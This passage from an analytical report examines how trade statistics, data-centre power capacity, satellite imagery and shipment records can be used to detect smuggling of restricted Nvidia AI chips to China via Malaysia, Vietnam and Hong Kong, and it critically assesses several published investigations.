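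Some servers apparently went on to China. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced machines reportedly found in Shanghai to its shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte needed serial numbers to trace the machines, and trade totals don't include them.

By 2026, Taiwan's exports were large enough that a suspicious flow would be harder to pick out. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that they rose 44.2% to $574.3 billion in the first eight months of the year, and that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of them. That is about $24 billion of these machines a month, most of them presumably for ordinary customers.

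South-East Asia no longer stood out among Taiwan's export markets. BusinessToday's *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (2026) reports that Taiwan's exports to the region grew by 42.2% in the year to August 2026, more slowly than its exports to South Korea. Taiwan's imports from the region grew by 77.6%, which suggests that companies were sending parts and half-finished goods in both directions.

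Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026) reports that Malaysia's imports rose 54.4% and its exports 61.1% in the year to October 2026. Electrical and electronic goods accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase in exports. Malaysia has a large electronics industry, so these totals would be high with or without smuggling. They also cover far too many products to extend the 2025 series for AI servers. Extending it would require Taiwan's figures for the individual product codes, which may well fall after November 2026 simply because shipments to Malaysia now need a US licence.

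### A $3.2 billion gap between Malaysia and China

A mirror comparison of the next leg produced much stronger evidence. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for the research institute Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is in the direction smuggling would produce if exporters hid the goods from Malaysian customs and importers declared them normally in China.

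China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's, too large a gap for several routine explanations. Freight and insurance might add a few per cent. A delay of days or weeks makes little difference over two years. Middlemen could have raised the price between the two declarations, but the resale prices in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling cases, are at most about twice the manufacturer's price.

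The country-of-origin rule is a more serious problem. If Chinese importers had followed it strictly, servers made in Taiwan would appear as imports from Taiwan even if they had passed through Malaysia. The $3.8 billion should then consist of servers made in Malaysia, where several manufacturers have factories. A Malaysian factory might have sold ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore or Hong Kong, which resold them to China. Malaysia would record these as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong, while China would record them as imports from Malaysia, so lawful trade would produce the same gap as smuggling.

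However, importers may not have followed the rule. A smuggler might list Malaysia as the origin to make the goods look ordinary. In Fisman and Wei's data, Chinese customs also had trouble distinguishing a shipment's origin from its route.

The analyst can test the lawful explanation by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong were large enough to support it, and whether those places recorded similar exports to China. Unit values would also help, because ordinary servers cost far less than AI servers. If the average unit value is high, the analyst would still need to check the dates, because China could lawfully import H20 servers until April 2025.

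The gap probably contains a good deal of diversion, but $3.2 billion can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on its value. The figure could include lawful servers and omit smuggled ones that entered China under other codes or from other countries. Chinese importers also have a reason to declare low values, because they pay value-added tax on what they declare.

Epoch AI's study of smuggling, which draws on indictments and press investigations, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. In two of the cases the study lists, prices work out to about $18,000 and $25,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, the $3.2 billion in the Malaysian gap would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 20% to 27% of the median. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million,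 so even at the low end of that range, the gap would account for only part of the smuggling.

### Gaps and surges without smuggling

Export values can surge because prices rise, even if no more machines are shipped. *Taiwan exports hit record high* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's finance ministry attributed the record exports of early 2026 partly to higher electronics prices. A newer AI server can also cost much more than the model it replaces. Higher prices affect a one-sided series, such as Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, much more than a mirror comparison, because both customs offices record the higher price. Counting items instead of dollars largely solves the problem where the customs code doesn't cover too many different products.

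Reclassification can also create a gap when trade has not changed. If Malaysian customs moved an AI server to 8471.80 while Taiwan continued to use 8471.50, the two countries would record the same shipments under different codes, and their figures for each code would no longer match. Adding the codes together removes this gap but brings in more ordinary goods. International revisions of the HS, made about every five years, can cause the same problem if countries adopt them at different times.

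Free zones are areas where companies can store or process goods without paying import duty. Some countries count goods as imports when they enter such a zone, while others count them only if they leave it for the domestic market. If a Taiwanese server enters a zone in a country that uses the second method and then goes on to Japan, Taiwan records an export, but the country with the zone may record nothing. Goods in transit can go unrecorded in a similar way. An analyst has to check each country's notes on what its trade figures cover before interpreting a gap between them.

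Confidential entries are a particular risk for products with few buyers. A statistics office may suppress a figure that would reveal one company's business, or move it to a general code or an unnamed partner country. A single large data-centre company could account for most of a country's server imports in a given month, so the shipments of interest may be missing from the published figures for servers. A sharp fall in one code that coincides with a rise in an "unspecified" category suggests that the office moved the entries.

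Even when a discrepancy at Hong Kong is genuine, servers that arrived there and then disappeared from the records may never have entered mainland China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, including one that says it obtained them from Malaysia.

### Smuggling that leaves no gap

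A mirror comparison detects differences between the exporter's and importer's declarations, so it misses a false description that appears in both. Suppose a Malaysian exporter describes AI servers as computer parts and the Chinese importer copies the description. Both countries record the shipment as parts under HS code 8473.30, so their totals agree and the servers appear in neither country's statistics as servers. Undeclared chips carried across a border also create no discrepancy, because neither country records them.

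Malaysian customs has found false declarations of this kind on the exporting side. In June 2026, it seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork listed them as "computer components" and they were bound for another place in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). An Associated Press report in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), describes another consignment declared as electric components. Malaysia has required a permit for exports of American AI chips since 2025, which gives exporters a reason to hide them from Malaysian officials as well as American ones.

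Whether such a shipment would have left a gap depends on what the importer planned to declare. If the importer had declared servers, the shipment would have added to China's server imports but not to Malaysia's server exports, as in Juniewicz's comparison. If the importer had repeated the false description, only the unit value might have revealed the shipment. The 72 servers were worth about $180,000 each, an implausible price for an ordinary computer part, but a monthly total that included thousands of cheap parts could easily have hidden it.

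## Checking imports against data-centre capacity and power

Customs records could not show whether the servers that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in early 2025 stayed there. Another check is whether Malaysian data centres had the space and electricity to run them. This is the main way to test whether a surge in imports has a lawful explanation, because AI chips use a lot of power and a large power supply is hard to hide. If a country imports far more chips than it could run, the surplus must be in storage or have gone elsewhere.

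### From dollars to megawatts

The calculation first turns the import value into a number of chips, and then the chips into power:

chips = V × s ÷ p

power = chips × w

Here V is the value of the imports, s is the share of that value made up of AI servers, and p is the price of a server divided by the number of chips in it. The power one chip draws in use is w, which includes its share of the power for cooling and the rest of the server. The analyst then compares the result with the capacity of local data centres, allowing for installation time.

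Taiwan's exports to Malaysia from January to April 2025 came to $6.45 billion, by kakashiii111's count. If these were all AI servers that cost $40,000 and drew 2 kilowatts per chip, they would contain about 161,000 chips and need about 320 megawatts (MW), or 50 MW per billion dollars.

Those two inputs are round numbers, but published figures suggest how far off they might be. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of about 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. That is probably the price of the chips without the rest of the server. At the high end, Thambiratnam and Gill describe a $2.5 billion cluster of 36,000 B200s that Aolani Cloud is setting up in Malaysia with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That is about $69,000 per chip, though the total may include equipment that customs would record under other codes.

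Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its own server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips need more. CSIS mentions Malaysian facilities that can supply up to 130 kilowatts to a rack (a cabinet of computing equipment). Nvidia's largest racks hold 72 chips, so that works out to about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses might add 30% in a hot climate, although this varies between sites.

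| Assumption | Price per chip | Power per chip, with cooling | Chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | $40,000 | 2.0 kW | 161,000 | 320 MW |
| All H100s, at the CSIS price | $25,000 | 1.7 kW | 258,000 | 440 MW |
| All B200s, at the Aolani price | $69,000 | 2.3 kW | 93,000 | 210 MW |
| Round numbers, but only 70% of the value is AI servers | $40,000 | 2.0 kW | 113,000 | 230 MW |

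The range is narrower than prices alone would suggest, because more expensive chips also use more power. Combining the lowest price with the highest power use would be a mistake, because no chip has both.

### Did Malaysia have room?

Peninsular Malaysia has one main electricity company, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), and investment banks publish its figures for data centres. The Star's *Data centre's robust expansion to drive electricity demand, says Kenanga IB* (2025) covers the period up to March 2025. Focus Malaysia's *Electricity demand surges in quarter two alongside growing demand for data centre* adds figures for June, and The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026) covers the situation a year after the surge.

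| Date | Power in use | Sites connected | Combined size of their connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 100 MW | Not given | Not given |
| End of 2024 | 405 MW | Not given | Not given |
| March 2025 | 485 MW | 21 | 2,800 MW |
| June 2025 | 603 MW | 24 | 3,500 MW |
| March 2026 | About 1,050 MW | 36 | 4,500 MW |

Unused grid capacity is weak evidence that sites had room for the chips, because developers ask for a connection large enough for the finished campus when perhaps only the first hall exists. The 21 sites connected by March 2025 were using only about a sixth of their connections, and the remaining 2,300 MW could have powered the chips in even the highest estimate five times over. Figures for future capacity are even less useful for this purpose. TNB had signed 43 supply agreements by March 2025, for a total of about 6,400 MW, and more than half of that was for sites with no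 supply yet (TNB, 2025).

Liew Chin Tong, then a deputy trade minister, gave a stricter figure in November 2025, telling parliament that data centres had declared a maximum demand of 1,276 MW. They were using 47% of it in June, according to Bernama's *The Rise of Data Centres*. The declared demand is much lower than the 3,500 MW of connections, probably because it reflects what operators expected to need at that stage. About 670 MW of it was unused, still enough for all the servers in any row of the first table. Some of the unused power may have been meant for other customers, and the low usage raised concerns about speculative applications for power.

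Actual consumption is harder to reconcile with the imports. Between the end of 2024 and June 2025, the load from all Malaysian data centres rose by 198 MW. If the new servers needed 320 MW, nearly 40% of them can't have been running in June, even if they accounted for the whole increase.

Installation delays could explain this. Servers that landed in April might have waited months for a finished hall, network equipment or a power connection. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that very large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, though operators would normally order servers towards the end of that period. The Star's figures imply a load of about 850 MW at the end of 2025, 445 MW more than a year earlier. That growth was enough to absorb the January to April imports.

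Later imports needed power too, so the comparison has to be cumulative. From June 2025 to March 2026, the load grew by about 50 MW a month, enough for roughly $1 billion of servers a month on the round numbers. Taiwan's exports in April 2025 were $2.74 billion. Malaysian data centres could not have put servers into use at that rate for long, so a year of exports at April's level would have left a large surplus. A brief rush to beat the expected US licensing rule would have left a much smaller one.

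The published loads are probably closer to peaks than averages. Focus Malaysia gives total consumption of 1,852 gigawatt-hours for the first half of 2025, an average of about 426 MW, which is below even the March figure. Servers also rarely run at maximum power all the time, so more chips could have been installed than the load suggests. Both points make the consumption test less precise.

Malaysia could have housed the servers it imported in early 2025, though with little capacity to spare. This result doesn't rule out diversion. On the same assumptions, the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records would correspond to about 80,000 chips and 160 MW, which is less than the difference between the estimates in the first table.

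### When the test fails

If imports did exceed what local data centres could run, the next step would be to look for lawful exports, because Malaysia assembles servers as well as using them. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has assembled server racks in the southern state of Johor since 2023. Super Micro began shipping from new facilities there at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). If each of those racks held four eight-chip servers, a month's output would use about 160,000 chips, roughly the number in the January to April estimate. Most of the racks may well be for other kinds of server, but relatively few AI racks would change the result.

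An analyst should therefore subtract Malaysia's recorded exports of servers before comparing imports with power. The analyst should also include imports from countries other than Taiwan, since those servers need electricity too. With both corrections, a large surplus would be much stronger evidence of diversion, although some chips could still be in warehouses.

A country can also pass the test because Chinese companies are using its data centres. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 MW in Malaysia by 2027, about twice the power that the early 2025 imports would need. Power use would not reveal whether such users logged in remotely or came in person. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models there.

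The method can't detect small diversions. A shipment of 1,000 chips needs about 2 MW, or 0.4% of Malaysia's data-centre load in March 2025. Even 10,000 chips would be too few to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimates. The US government evidently wanted something more precise, and asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister, quoted by Fortune, said the US wanted to ensure that the servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship".

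### What the outside of a data centre reveals

National totals are little help in assessing a particular buyer. If a company says it bought 10,000 chips for a site in Johor, an investigator can check whether the site exists and could supply the 20 MW the chips would need.

Satellite images are often the cheapest way to start. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Sharper commercial images show the type of cooling equipment, the number of units and sometimes the number of fans on each. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing the building can support. Epoch AI puts the counts of units and fans into a model that estimates the power available for computers, and also uses building permits and hardware specifications. Its *Introducing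 the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the resulting margins of error as surprisingly narrow.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much such estimates depend on other evidence. It estimates that the American site has 237 MW of power for computing and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. That is about 1.2 kilowatts each, close to the power per chip of a real H100 server. But the chips are Google's own, and Epoch AI bases its estimate of computing capacity partly on which chips were available and how efficient they are. It names Google DeepMind as the user but labels this speculative. A site run by a little-known company in Johor would be even harder to assess.

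The method also takes some skill to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI's published account doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but charges for access. Small sites are much harder to find than large ones, because a few hundred servers in an existing office building may need no new cooling plant visible to a satellite.

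Investigators can use other sources to check narrower points. A substation limits how much power a site can draw from the grid, and images often show whether it is finished. Planning approvals give the owner's name and the intended size, but the owner may later change the design or abandon it. Utility filings are the best evidence of use because they record electricity consumption, though they usually combine many customers. A site visit can establish that the building is complete and the fans are turning, but visitors seldom get inside, and from outside they can't tell Nvidia servers from Huawei ones.

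None of this identifies the chips, the people using them or where the servers went afterwards. An operator could remove controlled chips, install others and keep the power use about the same.

Electricity records for a single site could still help expose a deception, if an investigator can get them. In the Super Micro case, 2,107 servers were alleged to be dummies. The same number of real servers, with eight chips each, would have drawn about 34 MW in use, while non-working machines draw nothing. A low electricity bill would have been a good reason to open a few of the servers, though not proof that they were dummies, because new equipment may sit idle.

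### Planned data centres in Xinjiang

For Malaysia, analysts could compare public import figures with the country's data-centre capacity to see whether it had room for the chips. Inside China, they often start with a building and have to find out whether it contains any controlled chips.

Bloomberg published the best-known of these investigations in July 2025. Its reporters analysed investment approvals, tender documents and company disclosures, and found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, in western China. The chips were H100s and H200s, both under US export controls at the time, and most were meant for one state-backed compound, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Bloomberg also confirmed that a data centre was under construction in the desert outside Yiwu, a county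 in Xinjiang.

The documents and the building site are good evidence that developers wanted the chips, but Bloomberg found no evidence that they had obtained them, and US officials doubted that they could get so many. The difference between wanting the chips and having them is easy to lose in retelling. The Asia Business Daily titled its article *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, although the text directly beneath the headline reports the lack of evidence.

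Power would not have been much of an obstacle. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the planned data centres would need about 230 MW, and Xinjiang has abundant coal, solar and wind power. A satellite image of a finished site with enough cooling would not confirm that it held restricted chips, since Chinese-made chips also need cooling and the halls might be empty. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, says many Chinese data centres are underused because their operators can't get restricted chips.

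Chinese policy has since made the 2024 plans an even poorer guide to what developers installed. In late 2025, Reuters reported that official guidance told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, according to TechInformed. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* says one project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips was suspended. The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) says it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide. Some of the Xinjiang sites may therefore have opened with Huawei chips or not opened at all.

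C4ADS, an American non-profit that researches conflict and security, also searched the region's records, but its findings were quite different. For *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), it started with about 420,000 projects approved by the Xinjiang authorities and by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs towns and companies there. C4ADS picked out the projects that mentioned data centres, mapped the companies involved and examined two cases closely. American technology appeared throughout the documents, but the technology it identified was below the threshold for export controls.

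One of the cases was a surveillance system for a vocational school, contracted in October 2024 for 796,900 yuan ($113,000). Its specifications include Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 and RTX 3050 graphics cards, which are consumer products. Kondi is concerned that chips not subject to export controls also support repression, but for someone looking for diversion, the school would be a false positive in a search for "Nvidia" alone. Some other projects required only that equipment be compatible with Nvidia products, which doesn't show that anyone bought Nvidia products.

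The two investigations don't contradict each other, because Bloomberg looked for AI data centres that planned to use Nvidia chips, while C4ADS looked at any approved project that mentioned a data centre, even a school's computer system. Kondi also warns readers not to infer wider patterns from the two cases, so the report is weak evidence that controlled chips are absent from Xinjiang.

### From planned to installed

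A money total can blur the same distinction. Reuters reviewed more than 150 tenders, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures and found over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) of Chinese projects built around restricted Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) explains that this total includes plans and signed contracts as well as completed installations. It also covers buildings and power systems. Dividing it by $40,000 per chip would therefore give a meaningless figure of about 80,000 chips. At one site in Gansu, in the north-west, developers expected thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived. Some of the chips already in operation could be H800s from before the controls.

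In November 2026, Bloomberg found firmer evidence of installation in loan documents. The Chinese company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered equipment in a Shanghai data centre as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a serial number in the filings identified one item as a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A second company had described a server with GB200 chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Unlike H800s, Blackwell chips cannot have entered China before the controls.

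A borrower could lie about its collateral, but a lender has a financial reason to check that the equipment exists, while nobody has such a reason to check an investment plan. Nvidia could also compare the serial number with its own sales records. Satellite images and utility filings would have been no use here, because the rack needs only about 130 kilowatts before cooling, a tiny fraction of what a large data centre uses. It can nonetheless weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

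## Tracing individual shipments

Customs totals can show that servers went missing between Malaysia and China, but not who sent them. To find the sender, investigators use shipment records, which are customs or transport entries for single consignments and usually name a sender and a receiver. Data companies sell these records mainly to exporters and market researchers. Since 2024, at least two research groups have searched them for Nvidia chips bound for China.

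### What a shipment record contains

Most shipment records come from either a bill of lading or a customs declaration. A bill of lading is the carrier's record of what it agreed to move, for whom and to where. A customs declaration, the source of official trade totals, normally includes an HS code and a value because import duty depends on them. Data vendors sell both as "trade data", but only declarations reliably include a value.

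The federal rule *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* (eCFR) lists the 22 fields that the US government releases from import records for ship cargo. They include the names and addresses of the shipper and the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), a description of the goods, their weight, the number of pieces and the container number. The list does not include the price or the HS code.

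Data sellers try to fill these gaps. Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues (2021), in *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research*, examined US records from Panjiva, which is owned by S&P Global. Panjiva infers an HS code from each description and often estimates the value by multiplying the weight by an average price for similar goods. Even so, more than 60% of the import records had no value.

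An estimated value is worse than no value when the goods may be AI chips. If computer equipment averages $100 a kilogram, a 130-kilogram AI server will be estimated at $13,000, although its real price is about $300,000. An analyst therefore has to find out whether the trader declared the value or the data seller estimated it.

### Whose records reach the market

The United States releases a great deal of data on cargo carried by ship but almost none on cargo carried by aircraft. Anyone can buy daily data on imports by ship at production cost. Panjiva and a competitor, ImportGenius, sued for aircraft manifests under a law that Congress had amended twice in 1996. The first amendment added aircraft and the second seemed to remove them, according to the legal database Midpage. An appeals court ruled that the government has to disclose only ship manifests (Justia, *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States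 Customs and Border Protection*, 2020). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo* (2012) also keeps electronic data on air, truck and rail cargo confidential unless the owner agrees in writing to release it.

This is a large gap for anyone looking for AI chips, which are valuable enough to send by air. In 2019, 43% of US exports to China by value went by air. Flaaen and colleagues chose to study furniture instead of semiconductors partly because furniture rarely travels by air.

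The ship records have gaps too. Export records omit the foreign receiver, and companies can have their names withheld on request for two years at a time. About a third of the import records for 2021 lacked an identifiable shipper. But companies sometimes let these requests lapse. Walmart's shipments, for example, are mostly hidden but reappear in short bursts.

Vietnam and India are more useful to investigators. S&P Global's *Access U.S. customs trade data through bill of lading search* advertises import and export records with company names for both countries. Descartes Datamyne's *Asia & Australasia Coverage* also includes both, and attributes its Asian data to trade ministries, customs agencies and "other authoritative sources". It does not specify whether the agencies officially release company-level records.

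Mondaq describes a 2018 procedure under which Indian companies seeking protection from imports could once obtain transaction-level data from a government statistics office. In 2022, Revenue Secretary Tarun Bajaj told Business Standard that websites were selling records with traders' names, quantities and values, and blamed hackers among others. India's Parliament then made it an offence to publish such details together with the trader's identity. The maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine of 50,000 rupees (under $700) or both, according to lawx.in's *Section 135AA of The Customs Act, 1962*.

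Khaitan & Co's *Union Budget 2022* (2022) notes that the final law is narrower than the first proposal and has exceptions, such as when the trader has agreed to publication. Both large sellers still advertise Indian data. An investigator who plans to name an Indian exporter based on a purchased record should probably get legal advice first.

Neither large seller lists Malaysia or Indonesia. According to Trade Data Pro's *How can I obtain trade data for countries like China*, Malaysia, Indonesia, China and Singapore are among the countries that do not disclose their customs data. The company instead offers "mirror data", meaning the records of their trading partners. TradeInt, a rival, advertises in *From 5 Billion to 8 Billion Import Export Database* that only it can provide trade records for Malaysia and Indonesia.

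| Country | Company-level records on sale | How sellers obtain them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ship imports with both parties; ship exports with the sender only | From the US government | No air, truck or rail cargo; no declared values |
| Vietnam | Imports and exports | Customs and ministry sources, not specified further | Outsiders can't easily verify the source |
| India | Imports and exports | The same | Naming the traders may be an offence |
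| Malaysia | Sellers disagree | Partner countries' records, or a source not made public | Origin of any direct export record is unclear |
| Indonesia | Sellers disagree | The same | The same |

Mirror data can cover part of Malaysia's trade, such as goods arriving from India, but not shipments from Malaysia to China if neither country discloses its records. A record of those shipments must then come from another source, perhaps a carrier, a freight agent or a leak, and readers need to know which before they can judge the record.

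### From a keyword to a match

The search usually begins with product names such as "H100" or "A100", combined with an HS code to exclude unrelated goods with the same short name. Searching for part numbers and server models can find records that never mention Nvidia. Dell's XE9680, for example, is an eight-chip server, though some versions contain chips from other makers.

Analysts need to clean company names before they can count anything. The same firm may appear under different spellings, a trade name or a subsidiary's name. Data sellers assign each company an identification number to link these names, but their software makes mistakes, so comparing addresses and telephone numbers also helps. The named receiver may also be only a middleman. Most of the ten largest recipients of US container imports in 2020 were freight and logistics companies.

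An analyst can then compare what a firm imported with what it later exported. Suppose a Vietnamese company imported ten servers from Taiwan in early March 2024. Each contained eight H100s, weighed 130 kilograms and had a declared value of $280,000. Later that month the company sent eight "GPU servers" to Hong Kong, weighing 1,040 kilograms and valued at $2.4 million in total. The weight per server is the same and the value is 7% higher, so these are probably the same servers. If the exported machines had weighed 30 kilograms and been valued at $9,000 each, the company would more likely have been selling ordinary servers from its stock.

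Court documents provide real prices for this test. In a US smuggling case described below, a buyer paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, according to The Wire China (2026). That comes to $180,000 a board, or $22,500 a chip if all the boards were full. A later order for 300 boards, a mix of H100s and H200s, cost about $185,000 a board.

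These prices also help analysts estimate how many chips were shipped, because "one piece" in a record can mean a chip, a full board or a whole server. One piece at $180,000 is almost certainly a board with its chips. One at $2,000 may be a part for such a board, or a chip that someone has undervalued to save tax.

Duplicates can inflate the total. Flaaen and colleagues found that a small share of US shipments had the same bill of lading number as another, though some of these had different arrival dates and may have been separate deliveries. A carrier and a freight agent can also each issue a bill for the same cargo. An analyst who adds together the Taiwanese and Vietnamese legs of a journey will count every chip twice.

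Finally, an investigator needs a second source to confirm the match. A shipment from India to Vietnam should appear in both countries' records. For the last leg into China, the investigator usually has only the exporter's records and has to look for a company filing, a tender, a court document or an answer from one of the firms.

### Returns, repairs and spare parts

A search for "H100" in shipment records can also return heat sinks, cables, brackets and empty server cases made for the chip, because their descriptions may name it. Many of these parts need no licence, and their low price or weight usually distinguishes them from chips. Chips shipped to China before they required a licence were also lawful, whatever their price.

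Returns are harder to recognise. If a Malaysian customer rejects ten servers and sends them back, the records contain an import followed by an export of the same machines, which is the pattern an investigator is looking for. The destination helps distinguish a return from diversion, because a return should go to the original supplier. A shipment that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and back to Taiwan is probably innocent, but one that continues to a new company in Hong Kong is not a return.

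Exporters also ship faulty boards for repair, often at a nominal declared value. Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, so a shipment of H100s to Shenzhen described as warranty repairs is suspicious. Repair shipments out of China can also be informative, because any H100s in them must have entered the country earlier.

### C4ADS's Vietnamese importer and fifty shipments

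C4ADS, the non-profit that searched Xinjiang's project records, published a match of this kind in 2024. While helping the *New York Times* with an investigation, it found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company had also sent "similar server hardware" to a consignee in Beijing.

The strength of this evidence depends on how "similar" the goods were. A firm that deals in servers might lawfully sell AI machines in Vietnam and ordinary ones in China. Matching model numbers, weights and unit values would make diversion the more likely explanation. Without those matches, the company is a good lead, and an investigator would next check who owned it and whether it had its own data centre.

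In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) reported a larger set of 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The study also covers purchases by Chinese universities and the ownership of Megaspeed. A later section examines Megaspeed's reported $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports.

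The average shipment was worth about $268,000, slightly less than the $300,000 assumed for an eight-chip server in earlier examples. This is a believable amount for a small trader with one customer, but a few large consignments among dozens of single cards would produce the same average.

At the Lenovo price of $22,500 a chip, $13.4 million would buy about 600 H100s. That is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025. If many of the chips were older A100s, there may have been more than 600, but each A100 would count for less than one H100-equivalent.

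C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume because it counted only chips that the documents named. That is surely right about the total, but the fifty could still include mistakes, such as spare parts or a chip that needed no licence on the day it left. Excluding those requires checking each record.

Some of the shipments went to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, so an A100 sent there without a licence was diverted even if it later went to Russia. The record can't show who ended up using the chip.

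### Six shipments and their supposed users

In a smaller study from May 2025, the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner, working with the group INPACT, made bolder claims about the users. They described six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 in total, enough to buy about 29 H100s at the Lenovo price, and concluded that the chips were destined for two Chinese companies.

The evidence is better for the Vietnamese route. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam sent shipments of 8 and 16 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. A trade association's listing connects Etron Vietnam to the website of ETRON Global, a Chinese company. A press article identifies Elb as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, a publicly listed Chinese electronics manufacturer whose website has the same content as ETRON Global's. The sender and the recipient therefore probably belonged to the same corporate group.

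However, the records end in Hong Kong, and the study describes no evidence that the chips reached Suzhou. Elb's business was buying electronics and expanding into overseas markets, so it could have resold them. An electronics manufacturer might also handle boards for testing or repair. Neither possibility would make an unlicensed shipment lawful, but both weaken the claim that Suzhou Etron was the final user.

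The Malaysian route is much less certain. In February and March 2025, the logistics firm United Despatch Agent exported two consignments to Chengdu Huo Feng Technology. The goods flew with Malaysia Airlines, which shows that commercial records outside the United States sometimes include air cargo. The logistics firm seems to have been only the freight agent, and the investigators couldn't identify the supplier.

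One consignment was an "A100 GPU baseboard". All Eyes on Wagner takes this to mean a complete A100 card, but a baseboard is a larger board that holds several chips, and this one could have been full or empty. The other was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that doesn't exist, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. The investigators suggest that someone was disguising an H100, but the description still includes "H100", so a clerk's mistake seems at least as likely. The unit values would help identify both items. A gaming card, for example, costs a small fraction of the price of an H100.

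The investigators couldn't find the Chengdu buyer either. The buyer's address was in the city's High-Tech Zone, which also has an AI computing centre built under contracts with Huawei and other companies. The investigators suggested that the chips would probably benefit the centre, but an address in the same district is little evidence of that. Huawei also makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, so the centre is not an obvious customer for one or two Nvidia boards.

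The study also looks at how A100s reached Malaysia. A Mumbai company sold A100s to several Malaysian firms in 2024, and Indian importers had obtained A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch via Taiwan. These sales show that Malaysia had a source of A100s, but they don't connect any of those chips to the consignments that left for Chengdu months later.

The six records support the modest finding that someone declared A100s and what may have been an H100 for export to Hong Kong and mainland China when both chips needed a licence. The first receiver's identity is reasonably firm in the Vietnamese case, but only a name is known in the Malaysian one.

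### "SANDKYAN" and the limits of keyword searches

All of these discoveries depended on a trader writing "A100", "H100" or "Nvidia" on a form. A US investigation called Operation Gatekeeper involved far more chips, and hardly any of them would have appeared in a search for those terms.

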